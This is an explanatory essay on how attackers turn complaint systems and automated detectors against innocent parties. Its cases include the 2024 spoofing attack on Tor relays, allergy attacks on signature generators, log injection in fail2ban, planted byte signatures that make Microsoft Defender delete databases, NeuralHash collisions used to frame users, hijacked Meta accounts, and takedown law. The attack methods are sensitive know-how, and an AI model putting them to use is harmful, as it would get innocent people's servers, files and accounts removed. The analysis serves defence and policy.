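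Bourdon spent an hour or two searching his server for malware and found none. He also watched its traffic from outside the virtual machine, in case malware was hiding its activity, and saw no outgoing connections to port 22. When he checked incoming traffic too, he saw machines all over the internet sending packets that refused connections his server hadn't requested.

He runs two other relays, one at home and one in a Japanese data centre, with different internet providers. Both were receiving the same stray answers, which an attack on Tor could explain but a fault or infection on one server couldn't. When he wrote to the relay operators' mailing list, he learned somebody had diagnosed the same problem a few days earlier.

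The attacker's method would have been useless for finding vulnerable servers, because the replies went to the relays. The Tor Project concluded that the purpose was probably to get the relays blocklisted and cut off. Bourdon suspected the attacker might have deliberately chosen targets that automatically send abuse complaints.

*Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024), by Osservatorio Nessuno, an Italian group that runs relays, described the traffic as failed attempts to guess passwords. That is hard to reconcile with spoofing, since guessing a password requires an exchange of messages and the attacker couldn't see the replies. The complaint to Bourdon recorded only refused connections. The complaint system apparently treated these as sufficient, even though a single connection request is weak evidence of who sent it and is much easier to forge than a completed exchange.

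A host can often check such a complaint itself, because the relay's outgoing traffic crosses the host's network. If its records show no packets to the complaining network at the times listed, the accusation is false. Checking the records takes more effort than forwarding an email or switching off a server, and not every host keeps them.

### What the attack achieved

The Tor Project reported that a few relays went offline temporarily and that users noticed no effect. Osservatorio Nessuno's account during the attack had suggested a worse outcome, since it said that hosts usually take down a server after a few abuse notices, mostly without an appeal. Hetzner told Bourdon to check his server but didn't require a reply, and other hosts may have been just as lenient.

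One person replying to the Tor Project's announcement listed 12,407 addresses that the attacker may have spoofed. If the list is accurate and "a few" relays means ten, fewer than one in a thousand of those addresses went offline. This rough guess relies on an unverified list, but it suggests that the attack caused far more complaints than suspensions. Operators still had to investigate their servers and argue with their hosts, and some had to get their accounts reinstated. Some hosts had also blocked the directory authorities' addresses, which could make relays drop off Tor's list of relays even if nobody had complained about them.

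The Tor Project announced that the source of the spoofed packets had been identified and shut down on 7 November. It credited relay operators, the research group InterSecLab, and GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning across the internet. It didn't name the attacker or explain how the source was found. Bourdon had written that he knew of no way to trace a spoofed packet afterwards, and that useful tracing would need help from the networks that carried it. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* calls a hostile government a likely culprit but adds that activists or criminals might also have wanted to disrupt Tor.

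Relay operators soon reported that the spoofing was continuing. In the discussion under *Defending the Tor network*, one operator had counted 431 unexpected answers from port 22 at one relay and 66 at a second, which had started up only after the announcement. The operator's machines that had never run a relay had received none. This comparison is good evidence that somebody was still targeting relays, but it can't show whether the original attacker had returned. Another operator wrote that a provider had shut down a relay without asking questions first.

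The Tor Project traced many of the complaints to one company, WatchDog Cyber Defense, and advised hosts to treat its reports with caution. SecurityWeek reports that the company then began working on a way to recognise spoofed addresses.

### Filtering forged addresses

Networks have had a remedy for IP spoofing since 1998. Under a guideline now called Best Current Practice 38 (BCP 38), a network accepts packets from a customer only if they carry source addresses that belong to that customer. If the attacker's provider had followed it, the forged requests would not have left the provider's network.

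Filtering forged packets works only near their source, where a small provider knows which addresses its customers use. A large carrier in the middle of the internet passes on traffic from millions of networks and can't tell whether a packet with a Tor relay's address really came from that relay. The victim's host can't filter the forged packets either, because only the replies to them reach its network.

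Bourdon wrote in 2024 that many providers followed the guideline but some still didn't, more than 25 years after it originated. Even high adoption offers limited protection. If 990 of every 1,000 networks filtered their customers' packets, an attacker could look for service from one of the other ten. A provider that adds filtering pays for it while others get most of the benefit, which helps explain why some providers don't adopt it.

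Bourdon pointed out that nothing about the method was specific to Tor. Ida's server would have received the same complaints if Rolf had used its address. She would have had more trouble answering them, since she probably doesn't know how to inspect network traffic.

### Valid reports that recipients ignore

Many recipients of abuse reports, however, act too slowly. The DNS Research Federation's *DNS Abuse Mitigation Report* (2025) measured how quickly registrars and registries disabled domains used for phishing and malware. They disabled 13% within 24 hours in September 2024 and 20% in early 2025. They disabled 55% within seven days, so almost half were still working after a week.

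A larger study by Kyungchan Lim and colleagues followed 690,502 phishing domains from 2021 to 2024. According to the summary in *DNS abuse from retroactive to proactive*, a post on a forum for domain traders, the domains stayed reachable for an average of 11.5 days after detection. Criminals had registered about two-thirds of them for phishing. Many of the others were presumably legitimate sites that criminals had hacked. Suspending a hacked site punishes the victim of a crime, even when the report is accurate.

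PhishDestroy, a campaign group that reports phishing sites to registrars, gives a much higher figure in *When Abuse Reports Go Nowhere* (2026). The domains in its March 2026 sample had been active for an average of 943 hours, or about 39 days. But the sample contained only domains that were still online, many of them after several reports, so it left out every case in which a registrar had acted quickly. It is good evidence that some registrars ignore detailed complaints for weeks, but it doesn't show how long registrars typically take to act on a report.

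The companies' own figures are much better. The registrar NiceNIC (2026), which PhishDestroy accuses of inaction, said it received 28,176 complaints about 10,314 domains in April 2026, suspended 79.1% of the domains and took an average of two days to respond. Axur, which sells takedown services, claimed it succeeded against 98.79% of the phishing pages it tackled in 2025, and that they stayed online for a median of under ten hours. All of these figures could be true, because a few domains that survive for months can raise an average far above the median, and a professional that hosts trust may get quicker results than a campaign group or a member of the public.

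### Too quick and too slow

The itch.io case is close to a controlled comparison, because Linode and iwantmyname received reports about the same page and Corcoran gave both the same answer. Linode closed the case, but the domain he had bought through iwantmyname went down days after the page had disappeared. The most likely reason for the difference is that someone at Linode read his reply.

The .me registry suspended t.me in July 2026, on the day the US Treasury published its sanctions. But in PhishDestroy's sample from that March, two other .me domains had been active for about 16 days, even though PhishDestroy had reported each one twice and at least 14 antivirus products had flagged each. The registry's speed evidently depended more on who made the request than on how much harm the domain was doing. That gives an attacker a reason to impersonate an authority or to allege something that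 sounds like an emergency.

If abuse reports wait in a queue and a computer suspends the domain when a deadline passes, a real phishing page stays up until the deadline, and an innocent owner whose reply nobody opens then loses the domain. Trustname had a queue but did not suspend domains automatically, so the delay helped the criminals. ICANN's *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026), sent on 16 July, describes a page that stole payment card details. Trustname took nine days to confirm the abuse and blamed the delay on the volume of reports and its practice of reviewing them in order of arrival. It then suspended the domain but unintentionally reversed the suspension.

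Suppose two registrars each receive 500 abuse reports, of which 300 are true. One suspends every reported domain when its deadline passes, and the other never acts. Between them they suspend 200 innocent domains and leave 300 harmful ones online. Their combined suspension rate is 50%, which looks moderate but hides both mistakes. Telling both registrars to act faster would not help the owners of the innocent domains, nor would more caution from both take any of the harmful domains offline.

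Criminals can make this worse by choosing lenient registrars. Before it lost its accreditation, Trustname issued a press release advertising itself to cryptocurrency companies as a registrar that reviewed complaints by hand and rejected anonymous or unverifiable ones. Such a policy would protect Ida from Rolf, but she would probably choose a registrar by price and not read its abuse policy until she needed it. People who expect complaints have a much stronger reason to compare policies, so the strict registrars are left with more innocent customers to suspend by mistake.

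## Planted evidence that turns detectors on innocent files and accounts

An attacker doesn't have to report anyone if a detector will find planted evidence by itself. The attack on Tor still depended on strangers' security systems sending complaints. In the attacks below, the attacker plants something in a network's traffic, a server's log, a photo library or a social media account, and a detector responds to it without anyone complaining.

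### Detectors that write their own rules

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, often faster than people can write rules to stop it. In the early 2000s, researchers built systems that wrote the rules automatically. These systems collect suspicious traffic, look for a recurring string of text, called a signature, and block all traffic that contains it.

One of these systems, Autograph, treated a machine as suspicious if it tried to reach addresses where nothing was listening, because worms try such addresses while looking for victims. In simulations based on a day of real traffic, in which nobody tried to mislead it, Autograph produced a signature for a new worm before the worm had infected 2% of the vulnerable machines. At the best settings, none of its signatures blocked normal traffic.

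Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how an attacker could turn an automatic signature generator against the network it was protecting. The defence reacts to something harmless, as the body does in an allergy.

Suppose Ida's web host runs a system that writes a signature to block any string that turns up in 15 suspicious connections. Rolf rents a machine and uses it to probe unused addresses on the host's network, so the system starts collecting the machine's traffic. Without touching Ida's site, he then sends 15 requests that contain the address of her checkout page. The system blocks that string, which every customer sends when trying to pay, so Ida can't sell anything.

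The host could test each new signature on a sample of normal traffic before using it. If the sample contains 10,000 recent requests and 2% of the host's traffic goes to Ida's checkout page, about 200 requests would match, and the host would reject the signature. But if only one request in 100,000 goes there, the sample has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the signature would pass. The test protects large shops much better than small ones. It also can't protect a page that has no traffic yet, such as a Christmas sale that Ida opens next week.

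Other defences have similar gaps. A system can keep a list of strings it must never block. Autograph's designers found that even two to six entries prevented many accidental errors in web traffic, but an attacker can pick a string that isn't on the list. A system can also answer a suspicious machine and wait for its reply, which exposes anyone faking their address. Rolf would pass this check because he really is using the machine he rented, though he would leave its address in the host's records.

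Basing the rule on the flaw that a worm exploits is more promising than basing it on the text the worm sends. For example, some worms break into a program by sending it more data than it has room for. A rule that blocks only overlong input is hard to turn against Ida's customers, because their requests are short. But this approach works only for flaws that have such a clear sign.

Better pattern-finding won't solve the problem. Venkataraman, Blum and Song proved in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (2008) that, under common assumptions, every pattern-extracting algorithm of this kind must make at least a certain number of mistakes when an adversary supplies some of its data.

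Spam filters that learn from incoming mail are open to the same attack. Someone can send spam full of ordinary business vocabulary until the filter treats those words as signs of spam. The attacker might need to control only a small share of the mail. According to a general result in learning theory, an attacker who controls a share e/(1 + e) of a learner's examples can prevent it from reaching an error rate of e or lower. For an error rate of 1%, that is about one example in 101. This is a worst case, and an attacker who knows little about the filter would probably need more.

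### Forged log entries

Tools such as fail2ban and DenyHosts protect servers from password guessing by searching the server's log for failed logins and banning the IP addresses they came from. But a log entry also contains text that the visitor chose, such as a user name. If the tool misreads this text as part of what the server wrote, a visitor can get somebody else's address banned by typing it in.

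Rolf might use this to lock Ida out of her own server, or to cut it off from the company that handles her card payments. He could do it just by failing to log in, so he wouldn't need to forge packets, as the attacker in the Tor case did.

Tenable's *CVE-2006-6302*, an entry in a catalogue of software flaws, describes this problem in fail2ban, where the false address went into the login name. The developers of fail2ban and DenyHosts patched it, but in 2007 Daniel Cid showed in *Log injection*, an article on dcid.me, that both tools and a third, BlockHosts, were still vulnerable. He put the false address in other text that visitors supply. He could also insert a word that stood for every address, which blocked the whole internet, including addresses the owner had exempted from bans.

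The developers released new patches, and Grant's *CVE-2007-4323* lists fixes for DenyHosts in several versions of Linux. But on Full Disclosure, a mailing list about security flaws, one participant called the tools fundamentally flawed because even unprivileged users can usually write to a server's log. Cid replied that the earlier patches had closed one route and left his open, which tends to support the critic. Developers can correct how a tool reads each field, but on a server with many users, anyone who can write to the log may still be able to get an address banned.

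### Antivirus software that deletes innocent data

Many antivirus products search files for byte signatures, which are short sequences taken from known malware. Often the sequence has little to do with what makes the malware harmful. An innocent file that contains the same bytes is flagged too. In tests on four commercial products, simple byte patterns could replace 38% of the signatures on average.

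Bar and Cohen (2023), two researchers at the security company SafeBreach, set out to cause such alarms on purpose. In *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*, they describe cutting a malicious file down to 15 characters, which were still enough to make Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, delete a file's contents.

Bar and Cohen then found that they could get somebody else's server to write the characters into its own files. A web server logs details of each visit, and an online shop saves each new customer's name in a database. When they submitted the characters as ordinary input, the server stored them and Defender removed the log or the entire database. Kaspersky's product for Linux servers did the same. On a vulnerable server, Rolf could have wiped out Ida's customer records by entering the characters in her registration form.

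Other products did better. Avast and AVG scanned only certain types of file, and Trend Micro reacted only if the characters came at the start of a file, which an attacker can rarely manage. Products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, which rely on machine learning, didn't react to the planted characters.

Microsoft needed several attempts to fix the problem and didn't fully succeed, according to Bar and Cohen (2024), in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference:

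| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Bar and Cohen report the flaw to Microsoft |
| April 2023 | The first patch protects several databases but not the logs of common web servers |
| August 2023 | They report a way round the patch that uses an older database format |
| December 2023 | The second patch exempts records with that format's usual structure |
| January 2024 | They get round it again and list four kinds of database as still exposed |
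| February 2024 | Microsoft replies that it has made improvements and considers the balance right |

Bar and Cohen found that the December patch also made Defender overlook real malware if they gave the malware the exempted structure. Attackers can imitate the innocent files that a patch exempts, so a patch meant to reduce false alarms can let more malware through.

Microsoft said that it had improved its detection and built-in exclusions, and that customers could configure Defender to take no automatic action. It had earlier classed the remaining attacks as only moderately serious. Kaspersky told the researchers that the behaviour wasn't a security vulnerability, but said it planned some improvements. TechRadar's *Windows Defender could be tricked into deleting databases* reports that Microsoft decided not to pursue the findings further.

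Microsoft has a point, since malware can spread while an antivirus program waits for permission to act. But there is much less reason to act instantly when the suspicious file is a database the shop has used for years. Turning off automatic action on that one server would be sensible, provided its owner knows the setting exists and watches the alerts.

An earlier SafeBreach attack was easier to fix than Bar and Cohen's, in which Defender deleted the file that matched its signature. In *Aikido*, Yair (2022) used the short delay between detecting a malicious file and deleting it to make antivirus products delete a different file, one they had never judged malicious. That is plainly a bug, and Microsoft, Trend Micro, Avast and AVG all released updates. The attacker already had to be running a program on the victim's machine.

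### Harmless images that match forbidden ones

Companies look for copies of a known illegal image using a perceptual hash, a short code computed so that similar images get the same or similar codes. An exact comparison would miss a copy that had been resized. More than 150 organisations use Microsoft's PhotoDNA to find child sexual abuse material this way, and Content ID applies the same idea to copyright.

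In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos with a new perceptual hash, NeuralHash, before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would compare each photo's 96-bit hash with hashes supplied by child safety organisations. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff could look at the matching pictures and report the user.

NeuralHash was already on people's phones, so researchers could extract it and experiment. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek and colleagues (2021) slightly changed harmless pictures to give them the hashes of other images. A poster about the work, which calls this "Framing Innocent Users", reports a success rate of over 90%. Most of the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. Comparable attacks work on PhotoDNA and on PDQ, Meta's perceptual hash.

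To frame someone, an attacker also needs a code from the forbidden list. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) explains that the attacker must either know some of the codes, which are private, or add codes to the list. Apple encrypted its list, but Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, points out that anyone with an image on the list could compute its code. Possessing such an image is itself a serious crime. The attacker would then have to get more than 30 altered pictures into the victim's photo library.

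Apple planned to check each match with a second, secret hash and then have a person look at it. A reviewer who opens the file and sees a cat would presumably close the case. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) therefore treats deliberate collisions as another form of the false-positive problem, which operators already plan for. That argument is persuasive if someone looks at the picture before anything happens to the account, but much less so if the system suspends the account first or an attacker sends so many matching pictures that the reviewers fall behind. *Bugs in our Pockets* warns about this kind of flooding and suggests that protesters or distributors of illegal images might try it.

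### Matches that nobody planted

Accidental matches show how far a match can be trusted as evidence. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) computed NeuralHash codes for 202,599 unaltered photographs of celebrities' faces. They found 12 collisions, in which two different pictures share a code, and none in an equally large set of pictures without people. A collision occurred after about 70,000 tries, whereas an ideal 96-bit hash should produce one only after about 280 trillion.

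Twelve collisions are few for 20.5 billion pairs of photographs, about one in 1.7 billion. If the forbidden list held a million codes and its images resembled these portraits, a photo would have about one chance in 1,700 of a false match. Somebody with 10,000 such photos could expect about six false matches, well short of 30. The number could be higher for a parent with hundreds of nearly identical pictures of one child, because a false match for one picture makes a match for the others more likely. Still, requiring many matches protects well against accidental matches, but poorly against Rolf, who can send 30 pictures almost as easily as one.

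PhotoDNA uses longer codes and counts two images as a match if their codes are close enough. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one false match among the same faces at a strict setting and 32 at a looser one. The European Commission has cited a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 50 billion. That figure comes from a 2019 report by PhotoDNA's co-creator, who doesn't explain there how he arrived at it.

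The researchers consider their results a serious challenge to that figure. But if the figure refers to comparisons between pairs of images, the result at the strict setting doesn't contradict it, because the claimed rate would give about a one in three chance of at least one false match in 20.5 billion pairs. The 32 matches at the looser setting clearly do contradict it. Microsoft hasn't said which setting it uses. The strict setting missed 24.1% of the pairs that showed the same picture, compared with 17.8% for the looser one, so a company under pressure to catch more illegal images will be tempted to loosen the setting.

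Apple withdrew its plan after widespread criticism, so nobody could use it to frame an iPhone owner. But NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company hasn't disclosed, and a version that appeared on Macs in early 2024 has similar error rates. Apple reproduced all the 2026 results and told the researchers it was looking for solutions. Microsoft is discussing the PhotoDNA findings with the researchers.

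### Forbidden material in hijacked accounts

Collisions have mostly been confined to laboratories, perhaps because an attacker who has someone's password can get them banned more simply by posting prohibited material from their account.

The Israel Internet Association runs a hotline for people who have trouble online. *Hijacking and Blocking of Business User Profiles on Meta Platforms* (Ben Horin, 2023) describes about 170 complaints to the hotline since September 2021 that followed nearly the same pattern. Intruders got into a Facebook account, usually one protected only by a password, and made themselves administrators of the owner's business page or advertising account. Then they posted child sexual abuse material or support for terrorism on the owner's personal profile, and Meta's automated moderation immediately blocked the owner.

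The intruders wanted the ban because it kept the owner from stopping them and left them in sole control of an advertising account linked to the owner's credit card. Many victims found that they had paid for advertisements in places such as Southeast Asia. About 90% of the victims had a business page or an advertising account. In a small minority of cases, the intruders apparently wanted only to silence someone for political, nationalist or other reasons.

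Owners had 30 days to appeal before Meta permanently deleted the account, and Meta often told them its decision was final. About 70% also lost WhatsApp, another Meta service, a week or two later. Those who recovered their profiles didn't get their business pages or advertising accounts back. The hotline had a special channel to Meta for urgent reports, but Meta reserved it for danger to people and classed these cases as financial. Some victims got their Facebook and Instagram accounts back fairly quickly after telling Meta's lawyers they planned to sue.

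These complaints come from people who sought help in one small country, so they can't show how common the attack is. They are good evidence of how it works, because so many people independently described the same sequence. News reports describe similar cases elsewhere. In Boston, a woman lost an account that held 11 years of family photos after intruders changed her profile picture to the flag of the Islamic State group, according to WHDH's *Computer hack locks local woman out of Facebook*. In Canada, Megan Isenor lost a home renovation page with about 5,500 followers after intruders posted forbidden images on her Facebook account, according to Global News' *N.S. content creator trying to get social media accounts back*.

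By 2023 attackers had found a way to get a Facebook profile disabled without posting anything on it. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that they linked their own Instagram accounts, which had names made of random letters and numbers, to strangers' Facebook profiles. When the Instagram account broke the rules, Meta disabled the Facebook profile too. Which?'s *Why scammers want access to your social media account* describes a British victim who had a strong password and two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. He thinks the attackers copied the file that kept his browser logged in. The suspension also put his business pages at risk.

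A victim of this version writes in *Facebook Disabled Account Christmas 2024 Edition and a Happy New Year* that Facebook told people to appeal by logging in to the linked Instagram account, which belonged to the attacker.

An intruder may be able to get an account disabled or restricted without publishing forbidden material. Meta says it may disable accounts or restrict their features because of signals such as liking or saving content that breaks its rules, or belonging to groups it has removed for severe violations. These signals probably help catch people who collect illegal material quietly, but a friend is less likely to notice such activity than a post, and so less likely to warn the owner.

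Ben Horin wants Meta to develop tools that can tell a persistent offender from a hijacked account. Meta already has much of the information it would need. One victim, who worked in computing, received a series of emails from Facebook about attempts to reset his password and replied that he hadn't made them. That evening Meta suspended his accounts for breaking its rules, and at the same time emailed him that it had approved his new advertisement, which he hadn't placed. If Meta hid the post at once and had a person examine such cases before banning anyone, it would protect the public as quickly as a ban does. Real offenders would learn to fake a break-in, but that would take more effort than most of them make now.

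### Access and traces

The attacks differ greatly in how close the attacker has to get to the victim and in what an investigator could find afterwards.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Traces it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy attack | Ability to send traffic to the victim's network | The blocking rule, and perhaps the attacker's address |
| Forged log entry | Ability to attempt a login | The odd entry in the log |
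| Antivirus deletion | Ability to submit text that a server stores | An antivirus alert, unless that is deleted too |
| Image collision | A forbidden code and a way to send the victim pictures | The altered pictures |
| Hijacked account | The victim's password or an open login session | Login records that the platform holds |

Antivirus deletion is the hardest of these to investigate, because the antivirus program may remove the server log that recorded the attacker's visit. Bar and Cohen also got Defender to delete its own record of what it had detected. Companies often copy their logs to a central system as a precaution, but the copies include the planted characters, which can cause a deletion there too.

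The material planted in a hijacked account really is forbidden, whereas in most of the other attacks anyone who looks at the evidence can see that it is false. A person can see, for example, that Ida's checkout address isn't a worm or that a picture shows only a cat. The victim of a hijacking has to rely on who logged in and from where, which the platform knows and the victim usually can't prove. The Star's *Woman's Facebook was hacked and disabled her Instagram too* (2022) describes how a woman named Karina sent Facebook her driving licence and was turned down, then sent her passport and was told that the pandemic prevented a review. The documents proved her identity but couldn't show who had used her account.

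## Why recipients of reports remove first

A recipient that acts on an obviously false notice, as Google did against *Press Gazette*, may be careless, but it may also be saving money. By the formula applied earlier to Ida's web host, a recipient that counts only its own costs should act when the chance that a report is true exceeds

W ÷ (W + L),

where W is what a wrongful removal costs the recipient and L is what it loses by ignoring a true report. The law often makes L large and usually adds almost nothing to W. As Techdirt argues, a site that leaves infringing material up may face a very expensive legal bill, while one that removes lawful material only annoys whoever posted it. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, add that a site's terms usually disclaim responsibility for removals, and that few users could afford to sue anyway.

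A company that pays to check a report may still not learn whether it is valid. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society published a review of research on wrongful removals (Stanford CIS, 2021), written by someone who had handled removal requests at Google for years. According to the review, many large companies make a real effort to catch bad requests but don't know the facts behind most disputes. A small company without lawyers is especially likely to do whatever the complainant wants.

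W isn't always small. European law lets people ask search engines to drop inaccurate or irrelevant results about them, and Google disputes many of these requests, sometimes in court. Fiala and Husovec suggest that it does so because missing results make its product worse. Ida can't count on her host to dispute a report for her, because it would lose perhaps $10 a month if she left.

### The Take It Down Act

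The US Take It Down Act covers intimate images, including AI-generated ones, published without the consent of the person shown. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty for noncompliance at $53,088 per violation.

Suppose a wrongful removal costs a platform $10. If the platform expected to pay the full penalty whenever it ignored a valid request, it would save money by removing any image with more than about a 1 in 5,300 chance of being unlawful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, can't pursue every missed image, so no platform expects to pay every time. But if one failure in 100 led to a penalty, the threshold would still be only 1.8%.

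The Act does little to deter false requests. A requester must sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. The Act doesn't require an oath, sets no penalty for lying and gives the person who posted the image no way to file a counter-notice. It also protects a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith because its publication appeared unlawful, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The legal part of W is therefore close to zero.

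Rolf would have trouble using the Act against a photograph of a scarf, because a reviewer can see that it isn't an intimate image. People who publish lawful nudity, such as adult performers, are most at risk, because a reviewer can't tell from a video whether the person in it consented or whether the person complaining is the one shown. The FTC has also advised businesses to use hashing to stop removed images from reappearing, according to the National Law Review. If a platform does this after accepting a false request, the performer can't simply repost the video.

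The FTC wrote to major platforms on 11 May to remind them of the new duty, and it intends to enforce the Act "vigorously", according to Inside Privacy. It has also opened a website where people can report platforms that fail to remove images swiftly or have no process for requesting removal (FTC, 2026). Its description of the site doesn't mention complaints about platforms that remove lawful images. The letters and the website put pressure on platforms, but companies can't tell from them how likely a penalty is. A cautious company may assume a penalty is likely until the FTC has brought enough cases to judge by.

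### Deadlines in India and the European Union

Under rules in force since 20 February 2026, platforms in India have three hours to remove unlawful material instead of 36, as PPC Land (2026) reports. The government introduced the change as part of a package on AI-generated content, but *What has government laid down on AI labelling* (2026) explains that the new limits of two to three hours apply to all content.

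Suppose a platform receives 600 removal orders in one evening, and a lawyer needs 15 minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 150 hours of work, so the platform needs five lawyers on duty at a time if the deadline is 36 hours, or 50 if it is three hours. Few companies will keep 50 lawyers on call for such an evening, so most platforms will carry out some of the orders without checking them.

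Rolf can't start the three-hour clock himself. It starts when a court or competent authority flags the material, according to Onmanorama's *India tightens rules on AI content, orders 3-hour takedown of flagged posts* (2026), so he would have to deceive an official or forge an order. The need for an official flag follows a principle from *Shreya Singhal*, a 2015 Indian Supreme Court ruling that, as Stanford CIS explains, made public authorities rather than private platforms responsible for deciding whether online speech breaks the law. The two-hour limit is easier to abuse because it applies to individuals' own complaints about intimate images and impersonation.

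Relying on officials helps only if they are careful and honest. X challenged the Indian government's takedown practices, including its Sahyog portal for sending orders to platforms, and lost in a High Court. A critic of the ruling argues in Tech Policy Press that the system coerces companies into removing too much, because they would otherwise lose their legal immunity. Officials may also misuse such a power, as the county internet office in China did when it spent its days getting harmless jokes about a mayor deleted.

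The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosts to handle ordinary notices in a timely, diligent and objective way, but sets no fixed number of hours. A notice must explain why the material is illegal and give its exact location. A host can lose its protection from liability once it knows about illegal material, but a notice counts as giving it that knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. L is therefore small for a vague accusation, and the host can leave the material up at little risk. A clear and detailed lie still creates pressure to remove. The Act also provides for appeals and for suspending people who repeatedly send unfounded notices.

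The EU is much stricter about terrorist content. A host has one hour to comply with an authority's removal order, and penalties can reach 4% of its worldwide turnover. As in India, the shortest deadlines mostly follow official orders. The Take It Down Act, by contrast, attaches a fixed deadline and a large penalty to a private person's unsworn request.

### Cox v. Sony

In March 2026 the US Supreme Court reduced L for one group of recipients. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were infringing copyright, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court had held that knowingly serving infringers was enough to make Cox liable for contributing to the infringement.

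The Supreme Court disagreed. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can show this intent only by proving that the provider encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it.

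Sony objected that the DMCA's safe harbour, which rewards providers for cutting off repeat infringers, would then have no effect. The Court answered that the DMCA gives providers defences and doesn't itself make them liable for serving known infringers, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026). That answers the legal point, but Sony was right about the incentive, because a provider that can't be held liable has little use for a defence.

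Suppose that disconnecting an innocent subscriber costs a provider $500 in lost fees, and that ignoring a true accusation cost it $2,000 in expected liability before the ruling. To minimize its expected losses, the provider would have disconnected anyone with more than a 20% chance of being guilty. If the ruling cuts the expected liability to $100, that threshold rises to 83%. These numbers are invented, but the ruling gives companies like Cox more freedom to keep an accused customer.

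The effect on hosts and platforms is probably smaller. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most service providers will keep following the DMCA's requirements for the extra protection. They can still face other copyright claims, including vicarious liability, which applies to someone who profits from an infringement they could have controlled. Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy* notes that the appeals court had rejected that claim against Cox and that the Supreme Court declined to hear Sony's appeal on it. The ruling also doesn't affect reports of intimate images or phishing, so Ida's host has about as much reason as before to act on a report that her checkout steals card numbers.

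### The case for speed

Victims of intimate image abuse have the strongest case for fast removal. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in a announcement (FTC, 2026) that AI has made it possible to target anyone, including children. A platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake, but it can't recall the copies strangers saved while it was deciding. This argument is weaker for shops and news, where the harm from a wrongful removal may also be permanent. Ida, for example, can't make up her Christmas sales in January. A contributor to the legal blog Balkinization (2019) makes the same point about speakers who win their appeals too late.

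Rightsholders complain that the present system is too slow and puts too much of the work on them. The composer Maria Schneider told Congress that repeatedly having to send notices for the same files was ruining her business. According to a critique published by Nova Southeastern University, Urban and colleagues dismissed this testimony in a footnote while giving two pages to examples of mistaken notices. According to another critique, from the University of Akron, they studied the notice process without asking whether it adequately protects copyright owners. Both criticisms are fair as far as they go, but neither shows that the notices cited as mistaken were valid.

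Stanford CIS observes that many studies of wrongful removal came from academics or advocates with a particular interest in free expression, and that there is little data on recipients that ignore valid complaints. This is a gap because a recipient can keep its rate of wrongful removal low by ignoring every complaint.

In a study included in the Stanford review, Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren examined requests to Google concerning 9,890 web addresses in Israel. Two-thirds of the requests concerned damage to somebody's reputation rather than copyright, and most of those came from a single abusive sender. Only about 30% of all the requests were clearly justified, but at least 88% of the real copyright requests identified clear infringements. A recipient able to recognise that sender would have had good reason to trust most of the other requests.

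### Tests with defective notices

Some researchers have tested recipients by sending them complaints they knew were bad. *How Liberty was lost on the internet* (Ahlert, 2004) describes a test that Ahlert ran with Chris Marsden and Chester Yung. *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) reports on a larger version by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Dara (2011) tested prominent search engines and hosts in *Intermediary Liability in India*, and Copyright Evidence's *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)* summarises experiments on Israeli websites.

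| Test | Recipients | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Liberty", 2003 (Ahlert) | One British and one American internet provider | Claimed copyright in a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* for an invented foundation | The British provider removed it; the American one asked for more information |
| Multatuli, 2004 (Nas) | Ten Dutch internet providers | Claimed copyright in a text from 1871 for an invented society | Seven removed it |
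| India, 2011 (Dara) | Seven search engines and hosts | Sent notices with various deliberate flaws | Six removed more than they should have |
| Israel, 2013 (Copyright Evidence) | Video and image sites | Uploaded lawful and infringing clips, then sent notices | Half the video sites and 12.5% of the image sites removed infringing material; some lawful material also came down |

These tests are small and old. The Dutch test covered only ten providers, so its result is consistent with a true removal rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The invented customer in that test also ignored every message, because the researchers wanted to find out what providers would do when they had to decide alone. A real customer would often have answered, and some providers might then have kept the page up.

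The Dutch text had its date at the top and a statement at the bottom that it was in the public domain. The supposed lawyer wrote from a free Hotmail account. One host, Yourhosting, removed the page within three hours and told him that it normally required written proof but had made an exception. Another, iFast, sent him the customer's home address, telephone number and year of birth without being asked.

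Two of the seven providers did have a procedure and sent the complainant a questionnaire. He filled it in with a false address and the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall, and both providers then told the customer to remove the page. A questionnaire makes a false report slower to send, but the provider can use it to detect one only if somebody checks the answers.

Of the three providers that left the page up, only XS4ALL showed that it had read the page. It had a lawyer explain that the author was long dead. UPC refused because it couldn't verify who was complaining. Freeler sent little more than automatic replies, so it may have left the page up only because nobody read the complaint.

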